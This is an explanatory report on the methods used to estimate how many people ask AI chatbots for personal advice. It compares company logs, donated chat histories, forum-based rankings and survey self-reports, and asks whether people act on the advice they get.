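The logs also suggest that most people who ask about health do so occasionally. OpenAI reports more than 800 million regular users. A quarter of them, about 200 million people, ask about health in a given week, and about 40 million ask on any given day. Those who ask in a given week therefore do so on about 1.4 days on average (40 × 7 / 200).

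### Small shares of very large numbers

A small percentage of users in company logs can still be a large number of people. When OpenAI published its distress estimates in October 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania comes to 560,000 people a week, and the 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent comes to 1.2 million.

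The share with signs of heightened emotional attachment is also 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for people whose attachment to the model might interfere with their relationships, well-being or obligations. This figure comes closer to measuring dependence than any other in the company logs, but it covers only emotional dependence. It probably wouldn't include someone like Maria, who can't decide whether to go for a run without asking a chatbot.

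These numbers are much less certain than the multiplication makes them look. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially, and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, which can inflate shares this small. Some users also show more than one kind of distress, so adding the three figures to get 3 million people in crisis a week would count some people more than once. Any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic, whether or not they use a chatbot. The estimates show how many of them may be telling ChatGPT about it, but not whether ChatGPT made them better or worse.

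The number of people can also grow while the share stays the same. At 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1 million people. By August 2026, OpenAI said that more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT. If 1 billion used it every week and the share were still 0.15%, that would be 1.5 million people.

Company totals are also easy to misread because they count different things. Microsoft says that Bing and Copilot handle more than 50 million health questions a day, including those typed into a search engine. OpenAI's figure of 40 million counts people who use a chatbot, so the two can't be compared directly. A person who asks ten questions about a sick child could add ten to Microsoft's total but only one to OpenAI's.

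A sample can also be mistaken for the whole population. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* correctly reports Anthropic's 6%, then adds that this amounts to "tens of thousands of people" turning to AI for guidance. That is the number of guidance conversations, about 38,000, in Anthropic's sample. Claude had far more conversations than Anthropic sampled, and ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. If 6% of 800 million ChatGPT users asked for personal guidance in a week, that would be 48 million people.

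## What can outsiders learn from public and donated chat histories?

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's or Claude's logs, so they rely on public collections of chats, donated chat histories, and posts about chatbots on forums such as Reddit. They can often read these texts themselves, but none of the texts come from a random sample of chatbot users.

### Free chats in exchange for a record

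WildChat's creators used OpenAI's GPT models to run a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. Visitors needed no OpenAI account, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but they had to let the researchers record and share what they typed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a release with about 1 million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release has 4.7 million and runs to July 2025.

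WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, along with their country and state. Addresses change, so one person can be counted as several users, and people in an office that shares an address can be counted as one. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that about 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users, counted this way, had only one conversation.

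WildChat over-represents the habits of heavy users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with the logs of 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, sampled at random from groups with different numbers of active days. They used the same classifier to sort both sets of conversations by subject.

| Subject | Copilot users active 1–10 days | Copilot users active 26 days or more | WildChat users active 1–10 days |
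|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

WildChat's occasional users resemble Copilot's most active ones, and often differ even more from Copilot's less active users. Hicke and Tomlinson think this is probably because people who find a chatbot on Hugging Face tend to know a lot about AI already. Some of WildChat's traffic consists of large numbers of identically worded prompts for jobs such as translation, rather than conversation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of it. Part of the difference may also come from the products, since Bing Copilot belongs to a search engine and simple lookups made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the study.

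WildChat is therefore a poor basis for estimating how common advice-seeking is. Its unusual users may partly explain why practical guidance was only about half as common in its Australian conversations as in OpenAI's own data. Karnam and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know others will see their chats. Someone with a question about an affair has good reason to ask it elsewhere, although researchers have found plenty of sensitive disclosures in WildChat.

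In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected users' own reasons for writing each message, which no log contains. They paid 1,058 people on Prolific to bring two everyday tasks to a chatbot and spend up to ten minutes on each. Participants also wrote private notes on why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies, producing 10,174 notes across 2,155 conversations. In one example, a question about preparing for a trip looks like a general request, but the note shows that the user is an inexperienced traveler who is anxious about going abroad. A note like that could show whether Maria, the runner, was thinking of her own knee when she asked what causes knee pain in runners.

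ThoughtTrace can't show how often people seek advice in daily life, because participants had to think of a task on request. The instructions suggested tasks such as planning and decision-making, and the tutorial used planning a trip as its example. Travel was one of the more common topics, along with relationships and health. Jin and colleagues also warn that people who know they will have to explain themselves may express clearer preferences than they really have. They published broad traits such as age group and occupation but no names or contact details, and their terms forbid attempts to identify participants.

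### Histories that users hand over

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which for ChatGPT users includes their conversation history. Karnam and colleagues asked people to use this right and donate the data they received to a collection called InVivoGPT. Half of the donors live in the United States, where the GDPR doesn't normally apply, but Americans can download their histories too. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected such downloads from students at one American university. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that accepts histories from ChatGPT and Claude.

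| Collection | Donors | Reward | Size | Protection for donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InVivoGPT | 300 Prolific members with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity | $5 for the chats, up to $12 in all | 138,231 conversations, December 2022 to January 2026 | The researchers did not collect the profile file and will delete the chats within three years of finishing |
| Undergraduate histories | 36 students who answered flyers on campus | $10 | 10,536 messages, December 2022 to January 2024 | The researchers removed identifying details and kept no link between a history and its donor |
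| AI-Wrapped | 82 US adults who saw the study on social media | A humorous report on their own AI use | 48,495 conversations from 2025 | Donors could delete anything first, software removed personal details, and the researchers kept only the analysis |

Health was the most common subject in InVivoGPT, at 10.1% of conversations. Finance followed at 9.4%, then role-play at 6.4% and mental health, which included relationship advice, at 5.7%. OpenAI's share for health, fitness and beauty is much lower, at 5.7% of messages. Both figures can be right, because Karnam and colleagues grouped subjects differently, counted conversations rather than messages, and included only established users. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned the topics in InVivoGPT, and people who checked 50 conversations found its labels correct 70% of the time.

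GPT-4o also judged that donors treated ChatGPT as an advisor in 47.6% of exchanges. This category is much broader than personal advice, since it includes guidance on politics, history and technical problems. Health and finance together made up a little over a third of it.

The undergraduates asked about medical issues and job applications as well as coursework. But Ammari and colleagues sorted messages by kind of activity, such as seeking information or generating text, so their categories don't show what share of messages sought personal advice. They found that use fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays. This pattern can affect company figures too, since advice makes up a larger share of a log when students stop asking about homework in July.

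In AI-Wrapped, Fang and colleagues report the most alarming figure, that 73.2% of donors were flagged for relying too much on AI to manage their emotional and professional lives. But they prompted a model to find three "red flags" in every history, in the style of a comedian with a therapy license, which meant 246 flags for the 82 donors. Another model then grouped the flags under broad headings, and 73.2% of donors had at least one flag under the largest heading. We can't use this figure to estimate how common over-reliance is, because even a person with healthy habits would have received three flags.

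A narrower group within that heading, people who used AI in place of emotional support or therapy, made up 20.7% of donors. Even this figure is hard to interpret because the model had to choose only three flags per person, so it may have exaggerated a minor habit in one history and left out a serious one in another.

### Who donates, and what they leave out

Donated chat histories avoid a weakness of WildChat, because most donors wrote their messages before they had heard of any study and so did not have a researcher in mind. But people decide afterward whether to donate, and those with the most sensitive chats have the most reason to refuse.

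Donors to AI-Wrapped worried about being judged, even though the researchers would not keep their chats. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, only about a quarter of established weekly ChatGPT users donated their histories. Suppose 20% of users have asked about something they would hate a stranger to read, and 15% of them donate, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then only 11% of donors (0.03 / 0.27) will have such a chat in their history, about half the share among all users.

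Letting people delete chats before donating protects them and probably persuades more to take part, but it also removes some of the conversations that researchers studying personal advice most need. Recording how many conversations each donor deleted would at least show how much is missing. Donors have even more control when they pick single conversations, as the companion-app users in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) did. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce people's reluctance to share by having their 52 donors provide only labels derived from their chats.

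Rewards attract some people more than others. A student is more likely than a surgeon to export years of chats for $10, and a joke report about one's AI habits appeals most to heavy users. AI-Wrapped's donors averaged 591 conversations in 2025, and 72% were under 35. In InVivoGPT, 63% were under 35, 61% were men and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. Requiring at least 100 conversations raises the share of donors who have ever asked for advice, while refusals and deletions lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

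Larger collections also depend on who volunteers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used chat histories from 2,626 Americans recruited and paid by the company Measure Protocol. The histories contain more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini. That is enough to study fairly rare kinds of conversation, but a large sample doesn't correct for differences between volunteers and other users.

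An export also covers only one account with one company. If Maria plans meals with ChatGPT and asks Gemini about her knee, her ChatGPT history will show no health questions. Most people whose survey work Sehgal and colleagues examined also used other chatbots. Combining exports from several companies would help, but each extra download makes donors more likely to give up.

### Why therapy came first in the Harvard Business Review

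In April 2025, the *Harvard Business Review* published a ranking of 100 uses of generative AI by Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consulting and technology firm. Therapy and companionship came first, followed by organizing one's life and finding purpose, according to Search Engine Journal's *Top Gen AI Use Cases Revealed*. To make the ranking, Zao-Sanders read online posts, mostly from Reddit, in which people described what they did with AI, and grouped them by use. Belshaw points out in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the ranking came without a methodology, so readers couldn't tell how he had chosen the posts.

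A ranking of posts differs from a ranking of use because people are more likely to post about some uses than others. Suppose a log has 20,000 conversations about writing emails and 2,000 about emotional problems. If one in 2,000 email conversations leads to a post, and one in 100 emotional conversations does, the forums will contain 10 posts about emails and 20 about emotional problems, so emotional problems will rank first even though they have a tenth as many conversations.

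The order also depends on how finely the ranking divides each activity. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, writes that at least 20 of his top 100 uses were about writing. He counted therapy and companionship as one entry, though they could easily have been two. That entry made up only about 4% of his data, so a single entry for writing might well have come first.

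Zao-Sanders defends his work by arguing that the 4% isn't far from OpenAI's 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection, and that differences in method can explain the gap. This is a fair reply to the claim that the two studies contradict each other. But a share of posts and a share of messages measure different things, so their closeness doesn't confirm either one. The 4% also makes first place much less impressive than the headlines made it sound.

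His better argument is that forums contain information that chat logs don't. People writing under an alias may describe experiences they would hide from a pollster, and they sometimes come back to report what happened. Forums also show what people feel strongly about. Zao-Sanders gives the example of "AI psychosis", which reached the newspapers a few months after his 2025 ranking. Only a few people had such episodes, but the effects were severe and some of them wrote about it on Reddit. Reading forums may well work better than a survey for finding a new kind of harm early. He acknowledges that the method relies on few posts, favors certain sources and provides no demographic data, which makes it unsuitable for estimating how many people are affected.

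The 2026 edition used a wider range of sources, with nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, according to Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026). Ecoseven's *Terapia e compagnia* (2026) reported that therapy and companionship came first again, this time with 11% of cases. The increase from 4% to 11% doesn't show that this use nearly tripled, because the mix of websites had changed. Adding sites brings in people who never use Reddit, but a moving story about an AI therapist is also more likely than a spreadsheet tip to do well on TikTok.

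Ecoseven, an Italian news site, told readers that people use AI more for therapy and companionship than for work, but the ranking doesn't show this. Therapy and companionship was the largest single entry, at 11%, and work could still make up most of the other 89%.

### Following people, and checking the results

Companies could follow individual users for years, but their public reports mostly give totals. Totals can't show whether existing users are changing their habits or new ones with different habits are arriving. Microsoft let Hicke and Tomlinson study Copilot logs, and they found that newcomers explained most of the change over six months in 2024. Individual users changed little, and the number of different subjects and kinds of task each person brought to Copilot fell by 10% to 30%.

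Karnam and colleagues found the opposite among ChatGPT users. Their index of each donor's topic variety rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 in mid-2025. If they calculated it with natural logarithms, as is usual, that is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. Their donors had been active for almost two years on average, so slow changes had more time to appear. But people who use ChatGPT more have more chances to raise a new topic, which could explain some of the increase. Comparing each donor's early months with later months of similar activity would better test whether people come to consult a chatbot about more of their lives.

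Donated histories also let researchers calculate shares of people and shares of messages from the same chats. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of InVivoGPT's donors treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month, according to GPT-4o's labels. Companion exchanges made up only 9.1% of the average donor's total.

Researchers can also survey the people who donate their chats. In the InVivoGPT survey, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, and researchers could compare each person's answer with their chats. They could also ask about things that chat logs rarely contain, such as whether someone has a doctor or feels lonely. Ammari and colleagues collected no demographic data, which made the students harder to identify but also made it impossible to compare demographic groups.

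Public collections are easier for other researchers to check. Hicke and Tomlinson published their code and labels for WildChat, so anyone who doubts a category can change it and count again. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) combined WildChat with publicly shared chats from four companies' products and labeled almost 490,000 user replies for features such as whether the person accepted, checked or challenged an answer. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which pools 24,521 conversations between 5,000 people and 52 models from seven existing collections. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says there has been no independent source to corroborate company reports. The Observatory provides one, although pooling seven samples of volunteers doesn't make them representative.

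Protecting donors' privacy often prevents this kind of checking. Karnam and colleagues published their code but keep the chats private. Fang and colleagues kept no chats, so nobody can run a fairer prompt on the same 82 histories to find out how many of those donors relied too much on AI.

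## How accurately do people report their own chatbot use?

Phones and apps record how much people use them, so researchers could check people's own estimates long before ChatGPT existed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 44 such studies with about 52,000 participants. Most of the comparisons concerned phones, and most of the others concerned social media. On average, reported and recorded use had a correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that recorded use accounted for only about 14% of the variation in reported use.

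Averaging people's reports doesn't reliably cancel out their errors. Of the 49 group averages that Parry and colleagues checked, only three came within 5% of the recorded average, while 23 were too high and 23 were too low.

Errors like these can also hide a real connection between chatbot use and well-being. Suppose the true correlation between time spent with chatbots and loneliness is 0.30. If people report that time as poorly as they report phone use, and their errors are unrelated to loneliness, the correlation in a survey would be only about 0.11 (0.38 × 0.30), which a small study could easily miss.

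Whether people overestimate or underestimate their use can depend on what they are asked to estimate. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited it. It also cites a study in which TikTok users tended to overestimate their time on the app.

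Yang and colleagues asked 1,590 TikTok users about signs of addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down, and obtained usable viewing histories from 107 of them. Those with the most signs watched for an average of 1 hour 27 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for those with the fewest. Yet a program given only the viewing data identified just 46% of the people with the most signs. Records measure time better than memory does, but they can't replace asking people whether they find a habit hard to give up, which is part of dependence.

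### Why answers go wrong, and in which direction

People have trouble recalling things they do often, briefly and in the middle of something else. Parry and colleagues describe much media use this way, and the description also fits a lot of chatbot use. If Maria, the runner with the sore knee, is waiting for a bus and spends ten seconds asking a chatbot whether to ice it, she may not remember asking a month later. Forgetting brief episodes makes the reported figure too low.

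When a pollster asks how often they did something last month, most people think of a typical week and multiply instead of counting. Someone who asks a chatbot about her knee five times a week when it hurts, and never when it doesn't, might answer "twenty times" or "never", depending on which week she considers typical. This can make the reported figure too high or too low, especially for advice, which people tend to need in bursts.

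People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which adds to the number who say they did something "in the past month". But people underreport their use when they don't recognize AI, such as when someone reads an AI summary in a search engine and tells a pollster that they never use AI.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, can lead people to underreport or overreport their chatbot use. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave their husband may not want to tell a stranger. But in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas explains that people whose employers encourage AI could exaggerate their use because they think they ought to be using it more. The same respondents could therefore overstate how much they use AI at work and understate how much they use it for marriage advice.

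### Do students hide their AI use?

In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) note that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. To test whether embarrassment leads students to underreport their use, they asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers, because a student who is ashamed of using AI has no reason to hide what other students do. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, the students' estimate of their peers' use was about 30 points higher than the use they reported for themselves.

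Kale attributes the gap to shame. He told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that students don't want their peers to think they're dishonest or can't do the work. They may also fear punishment, since some teachers allow AI if students cite it and others ban it, as the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* points out.

But the students may have overestimated their peers. If everyone told the truth about themselves and knew the truth about everyone else, the two averages would match. If they differ, at least one is wrong, but the gap alone can't establish which. Suppose 50% of students say they use AI, and students estimate on average that 80% of their peers do. The true figure could be 50%, 80% or anything in between. Students are likely to notice the three classmates with ChatGPT open and overlook the ten working without it. They also tend to overestimate how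 much other students drink, only partly because they are embarrassed about their own drinking.

List experiments give stronger evidence of concealment because they don't require anyone to guess about other people. One group sees a few harmless statements, and another sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found that students concealed cheating with AI when asked directly.

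Embarrassment therefore probably explains some of the 30 points, but nobody can say how many. The result also may not apply to personal advice. Unlike cheating, asking about a sore knee breaks no rule, and Maria would probably mention it to anyone who asked. People are more likely to hide questions about affairs, debts or suicidal thoughts, where an undercount would matter most.

### Asking to be told, or asking for help thinking

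Cheng and colleagues compared what 52 people said about their personal use of chatbots with the chat histories they donated. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. A classifier labeled 30,645 of them, or about 22%, as messages on subjective personal questions.

It then separated requests to be told something from requests for help thinking it through. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is asking the chatbot to judge, while one who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair keeps the judgment for themselves. Cheng and colleagues made this distinction for four kinds of task (understanding people, judging right and wrong, choosing what to do, and writing to others), which gave eight roles a chatbot could play.

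Before seeing any results, the donors chose the roles they had used AI for in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Picking one of the eight roles at random would have produced six or seven correct answers, so the donors did a little better than chance.

Donors were also more likely to underrate "tell me" roles than "help me think" roles. When a "tell me" role was among a donor's three most frequent, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for "help me think" roles. Having the chatbot make a decision was the most common role in the messages but came third in the donors' rankings.

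Part of this gap may arise because the donors and the classifier worked from differently worded descriptions of the roles. The table shows three of these roles.

| What donors read | What the classifier looked for | Example given to illustrate the role |
|---|---|---|
| "Decide what I should do." | A request to make or approve a decision, or to choose one course of action | "What should my fitness goals be?" |
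| "Help me think through possible options or next steps." | A request for possible approaches, without a choice among them | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| "Help me get more information to make a judgment." | A request for relevant considerations or perspectives, without a verdict | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |

The classifier would probably label Maria's question, "Should I keep training on this knee?", as a request for a decision because of how she phrased it. But she might sincerely say that she was thinking through her options, since she always meant to decide for herself.

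The third row has a bigger problem. Someone who looks up facts before deciding could reasonably say they were getting "more information to make a judgment", but the classifier excludes factual questions. Donors ranked this role second, but it came second to last in their messages. The wording could explain some of that drop even if the donors remembered everything perfectly.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Two people independently labeled 219 messages. The classifier's agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.67 and 0.71, and their agreement with each other was 0.67, so the classifier did about as well as a person. It was much worse at identifying one "tell me" role, interpreting a situation or someone's behavior. It gave 30 messages that label, and one person agreed on nine of them and the other on 14. Many of the rest were requests for a moral judgment, which is still a "tell me"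 role, but others weren't personal questions at all.

Mistakes like that can easily change which role comes first in someone's history, so the figure of 12 out of 52 is less reliable than the broader division. The classifier labeled 120 of the test messages as "tell me", while the two people labeled 108 and 106 that way. It overcounted, but not by enough to explain a gap between 49% and 19%. When Cheng and colleagues left out the writing roles, the gap remained, at 58% and 22%.

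After the tool showed donors their patterns, with examples from their own messages, 92% agreed that its report was accurate, and two thirds expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" This is some evidence that donors had misjudged their habits, although people also tend to believe official-looking analyses of themselves. The labels "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself" could also have affected their reactions, since most people would rather be the second kind of user.

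Cheng and colleagues also compared each donor's messages with the same donor's earlier ones, and found that the odds of a personal question being a "tell me" request rose by about 40% a year. If half of someone's personal questions were "tell me" requests at first, about 58% would be a year later. A person could easily miss such a gradual change. But the share of "tell me" requests among all of a donor's messages didn't clearly rise, partly because donors asked chatbots to write personal messages for them less often.

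Messages per donor doubled each year, so the number of "tell me" requests grew quickly even though their share of messages hardly changed. Some of this growth comes from how the study chose its donors. All 52 were regular users in 2026, so the study left out anyone who had tried chatbots for personal questions and given up.

### Three answers about companionship

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and 237 of them also donated chats. The study produced three very different figures for companionship.

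| Evidence | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as their "primary use" | All 1,131 users | 11.8% |
| Described their relationship with chatbots in words that suggest companionship | All 1,131 users | 51.0% |
| Had at least one conversation that a classifier labeled as companionship | 237 donors | 92.9% |

All three figures could be accurate, because they measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that most users hide or fail to notice what they are doing. The first question made people choose one main purpose, and someone who uses Character.AI mostly for fun and sometimes for company should answer "entertainment". The option that counted as companionship was labeled "Social/Relational" and had an abstract description about "interaction with social value", so some people who thought of a character as a friend might not have realized it applied to them.

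The second question asked users to describe the relationship in a few keywords and gave "friend", "system", "partner" and "tool" as examples. Zhang and colleagues counted "friend" and "partner" as signs of companionship. A user who just copied an example could therefore be counted, so the 51.0% partly reflects the question's wording.

The third measure requires only one companionship conversation, and donors gave an average of about 20 conversations each. If an eighth of conversations involved companionship, spread evenly and independently, about 93% of people with 20 conversations would have at least one. The real share of conversations was probably much higher, since emotional support and romantic role-play were very common in the donated chats. But on a site built for role-play, a love scene can be part of a story, and a person who enjoys writing such scenes could honestly call them entertainment.

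Another result in the study conflicts with the 92.9% figure. Zhang and colleagues write that 47.8% of people who didn't choose companionship as their main use had at least one such conversation. For both figures to be right, about 205 of the 237 donors would need to have chosen companionship, but only about 133 people in the whole survey did. At least one of the figures must be wrong or describe something else.

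Compared with the other users, the donors were also more likely to be single, had used the site for longer, disclosed more to chatbots and reported lower well-being. To donate, they had to install a browser extension. They received $20 extra, and could choose which chats to share and remove sensitive parts. It isn't clear whether they were heavier users, because the study's text describes them that way but its statistical table links more intense use with a lower chance of donating. Naming companionship as their main use made no clear difference to whether people donated.

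So the jump from 11.8% to 92.9% can't be used to measure under-reporting. A fairer test than any of the three measures would be to describe a companionship conversation in plain words, ask donors whether they had ever had one, and check their answers against their complete chat histories.

### Predicting what one would do

People may also misjudge how often they would use a chatbot. In Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants who could use a chatbot for short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you note, used it on 47% of them. A separate group, who only read the tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

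This is weaker evidence about survey answers than it first appears. The second group wasn't recalling anything, and the study compared only the groups, so it can't show that any one person misjudged their own behavior. A preference is also different from a prediction, since people can prefer to do sums themselves and still use a chatbot placed just below the answer box, as it was here. Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the participant was only curious or checking an answer. Participants were doing paid online tasks, and 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions, which suggests that many wanted to finish with little effort.

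The study gives pollsters a reason to avoid asking what people "would" do. Someone who says they would never ask a chatbot about their marriage is describing an intention, and may act differently on a bad night.

It also suggests how a habit could grow without people noticing. In another experiment, participants who first had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later ones, compared with 27.7% for those who first worked alone. In a further experiment, people expected AI to save about 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8. These experiments used simple tasks in single sessions, so they can't show whether people who ask for advice once come to ask more often over several months.

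### Would better questions help?

Yang and colleagues cite earlier advice to use specific wording and multiple-choice answers. Specific questions help people remember, as Pew's list of eight health-related reasons probably did.

The phone studies offer little evidence that changing the form of a question makes people's answers more accurate. Parry and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between rating scales and direct estimates, or between questions about time and questions about the number of uses. But only six of their 66 results came from rating scales, so they could have missed a real difference.

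When a survey asks about a shorter period, people have less to forget, but mistakes about dates matter more. Suppose 8% of adults asked a chatbot about their health in the past week, and another 10% last asked the week before. If a fifth of the second group think they asked within the past week, the survey will find 10% instead of 8%, a quarter too high. A question about the past year would count the same people correctly whichever week they remembered.

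Asking about a shorter period also won't fix a misunderstanding about what counts. Cheng and colleagues asked donors about the past six months. When the researchers compared the answers with messages from only those months, they found that donors still missed or ranked low 49% of their frequent "tell me" roles, compared with 19% of their other frequent roles.

Diaries ask people each evening what they did that day, so they should catch many of the brief chats that people would forget within a month. But keeping a diary takes effort, so the people who finish may be unusual, and paying attention to a habit can change it. After seeing their results, 19 of the 52 donors in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they meant to ask chatbots less often what to think or do. Nobody checked whether they followed through, but a diary could lead people to make the same resolution while their use was still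 being measured.

A cheaper option would be to ask respondents to scroll through their recent chats before they answer. Most chatbots keep a dated list, which could help people remember chats and when they happened. Researchers would have to test how many respondents looked. Checking the list would not recover deleted chats or make people more willing to tell a pollster what they found.

Indirect questions are meant for people who would rather not admit to using chatbots, but they can make an estimate worse. Asking people about their peers avoids embarrassment but makes them guess. List experiments avoid the guessing but are less precise than direct questions. A direct question to 1,000 people has a margin of random error of about 3 points. A list experiment splits the same people into two groups and compares how many statements people in each group say are true of them, on average. If the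 number typically varies by about one from person to person, the margin is about 12 points.

Careless respondents can also make a list experiment show a behavior that doesn't exist. Suppose one group sees four statements, the other sees five, and a tenth of the respondents in each group pick a number at random. Their answers will average 2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, which adds 5 percentage points to the estimate for the whole sample. If 2% of people really do something and everyone else answers accurately, the estimate will be about 7%.

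Indirect questions cannot recover what people have forgotten. In the Prolific survey by Sehgal and colleagues, an indirect list question produced a barely higher estimate of AI use than a direct question, and donated chat histories suggested that both estimates were far too low.

### Is there a general correction factor?

Judging by the phone studies, no single multiplier would correct every survey figure. People overreported their use as often as they underreported it. About 92% of the variation in the correlations that Parry and colleagues collected reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and none of the characteristics they tested, such as the kind of device or question, explained those differences.

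The chatbot studies can't provide such a number either. Adding the 30-point gap between students and their peers to Pew's 20% for medical advice would give 50% of adults, which is more than the 49% who use chatbots at all. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people rank their own uses correctly, and all their donors already used chatbots for personal matters, so their study can't show how many people who ask chatbots for advice tell pollsters that they never do.

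Researchers could correct for misreporting on a particular survey question. They could ask it of a random sample, collect complete chat histories from some of the respondents, and count how many wrongly said no and how many wrongly said yes. From those counts they could estimate the question's sensitivity and specificity, then correct the survey result with the same formula used to correct a classifier.

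Suppose 20% of adults say they have asked a chatbot for advice on some subject. If 80% of those who have done so say yes (sensitivity) and 96% of those who haven't say no (specificity), the true figure is about 21% (0.16 / 0.76). If sensitivity is only 60% and specificity is 98%, it is about 31% (0.18 / 0.58). These rates are invented, but both pairs seem plausible, so the same survey result could mean either figure.

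Such a correction would apply only to that question, in that population, at about that time. It would also be valid only if people who donate their chats answer surveys as accurately as people who refuse. That is unlikely for embarrassing subjects, because someone who hides a conversation from a pollster has the same reason to keep it out of a donated history.

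## Does asking for advice mean following it?

Even if we knew exactly how many people ask chatbots for advice, we wouldn't know how many act on it. A chat log wouldn't show that Maria, the runner with the sore knee, later cancelled her physiotherapy appointment. Researchers could ask her in a survey, though most surveys don't include the question, and even she can't be sure what she would have done without the chatbot.

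### A laboratory measure

Psychologists get around the missing comparison by asking for an answer before they give any advice. Their standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a man plans to save $200 a month. A chatbot recommends $400, and he settles on $350. The weight of advice is (350 − 200) / (400 − 200) = 0.75, so he moved three quarters of the way towards the chatbot's figure. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and 1 means he followed it fully. If he reacted against it and saved only $150, the weight would be −0.25.

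The formula uses his first answer as an estimate of what he would have done without the chatbot. This is reasonable over a few minutes, but some people change their minds without any advice, so a careful experiment also includes a group that answers twice and gets none. If the chatbot recommends the $200 he already had in mind, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. The reply may still have affected him a good deal, for example by stopping him from asking a friend who would have talked him into saving more.

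The measure works much less well for a woman deciding whether to leave her partner. Researchers could code staying as 0 and leaving as 1, but that scale has no place for moving out for a month, or for couples counselling, which the chatbot may recommend. They could instead ask how likely she is to leave, and find that her answer rose from 30% to 60%. But the chatbot didn't recommend a percentage, so they can't fill in the bottom of the fraction. She may also have had no first answer until the researchers asked for one, and having to state it could affect what she decides.

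### What people said they did weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, used self-reports instead of a numerical measure, asking people afterwards whether they had followed the advice. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific, broadly matching the census. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly assigned control group, about a ninth of the sample, talked to it about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

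Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group also got suggestions, but about hobbies, and trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager. Neither percentage, nor the 16-point gap between them, measures how many people changed their behavior because of the chatbot. Measuring that would require a comparison group with the same problems and no advice. For example, if 75% of people talked to their manager after a chatbot told them to, and 50% of similar people did so without advice, the chatbot would have changed what 25 in 100 people did.

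Another comparison in the trial gives clearer evidence that the chatbot's advice influenced people. The researchers again randomized participants, this time by whether the chatbot received their personal details. The reported rate of following advice was 77.7% with the details and 73.6% without them. Both groups had discussed personal problems, so the chatbot's access to the details probably caused the 4-point difference in reported rates. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This suggests that they weren't only reporting things they already planned to do, although the researchers did not control how surprising the advice was.

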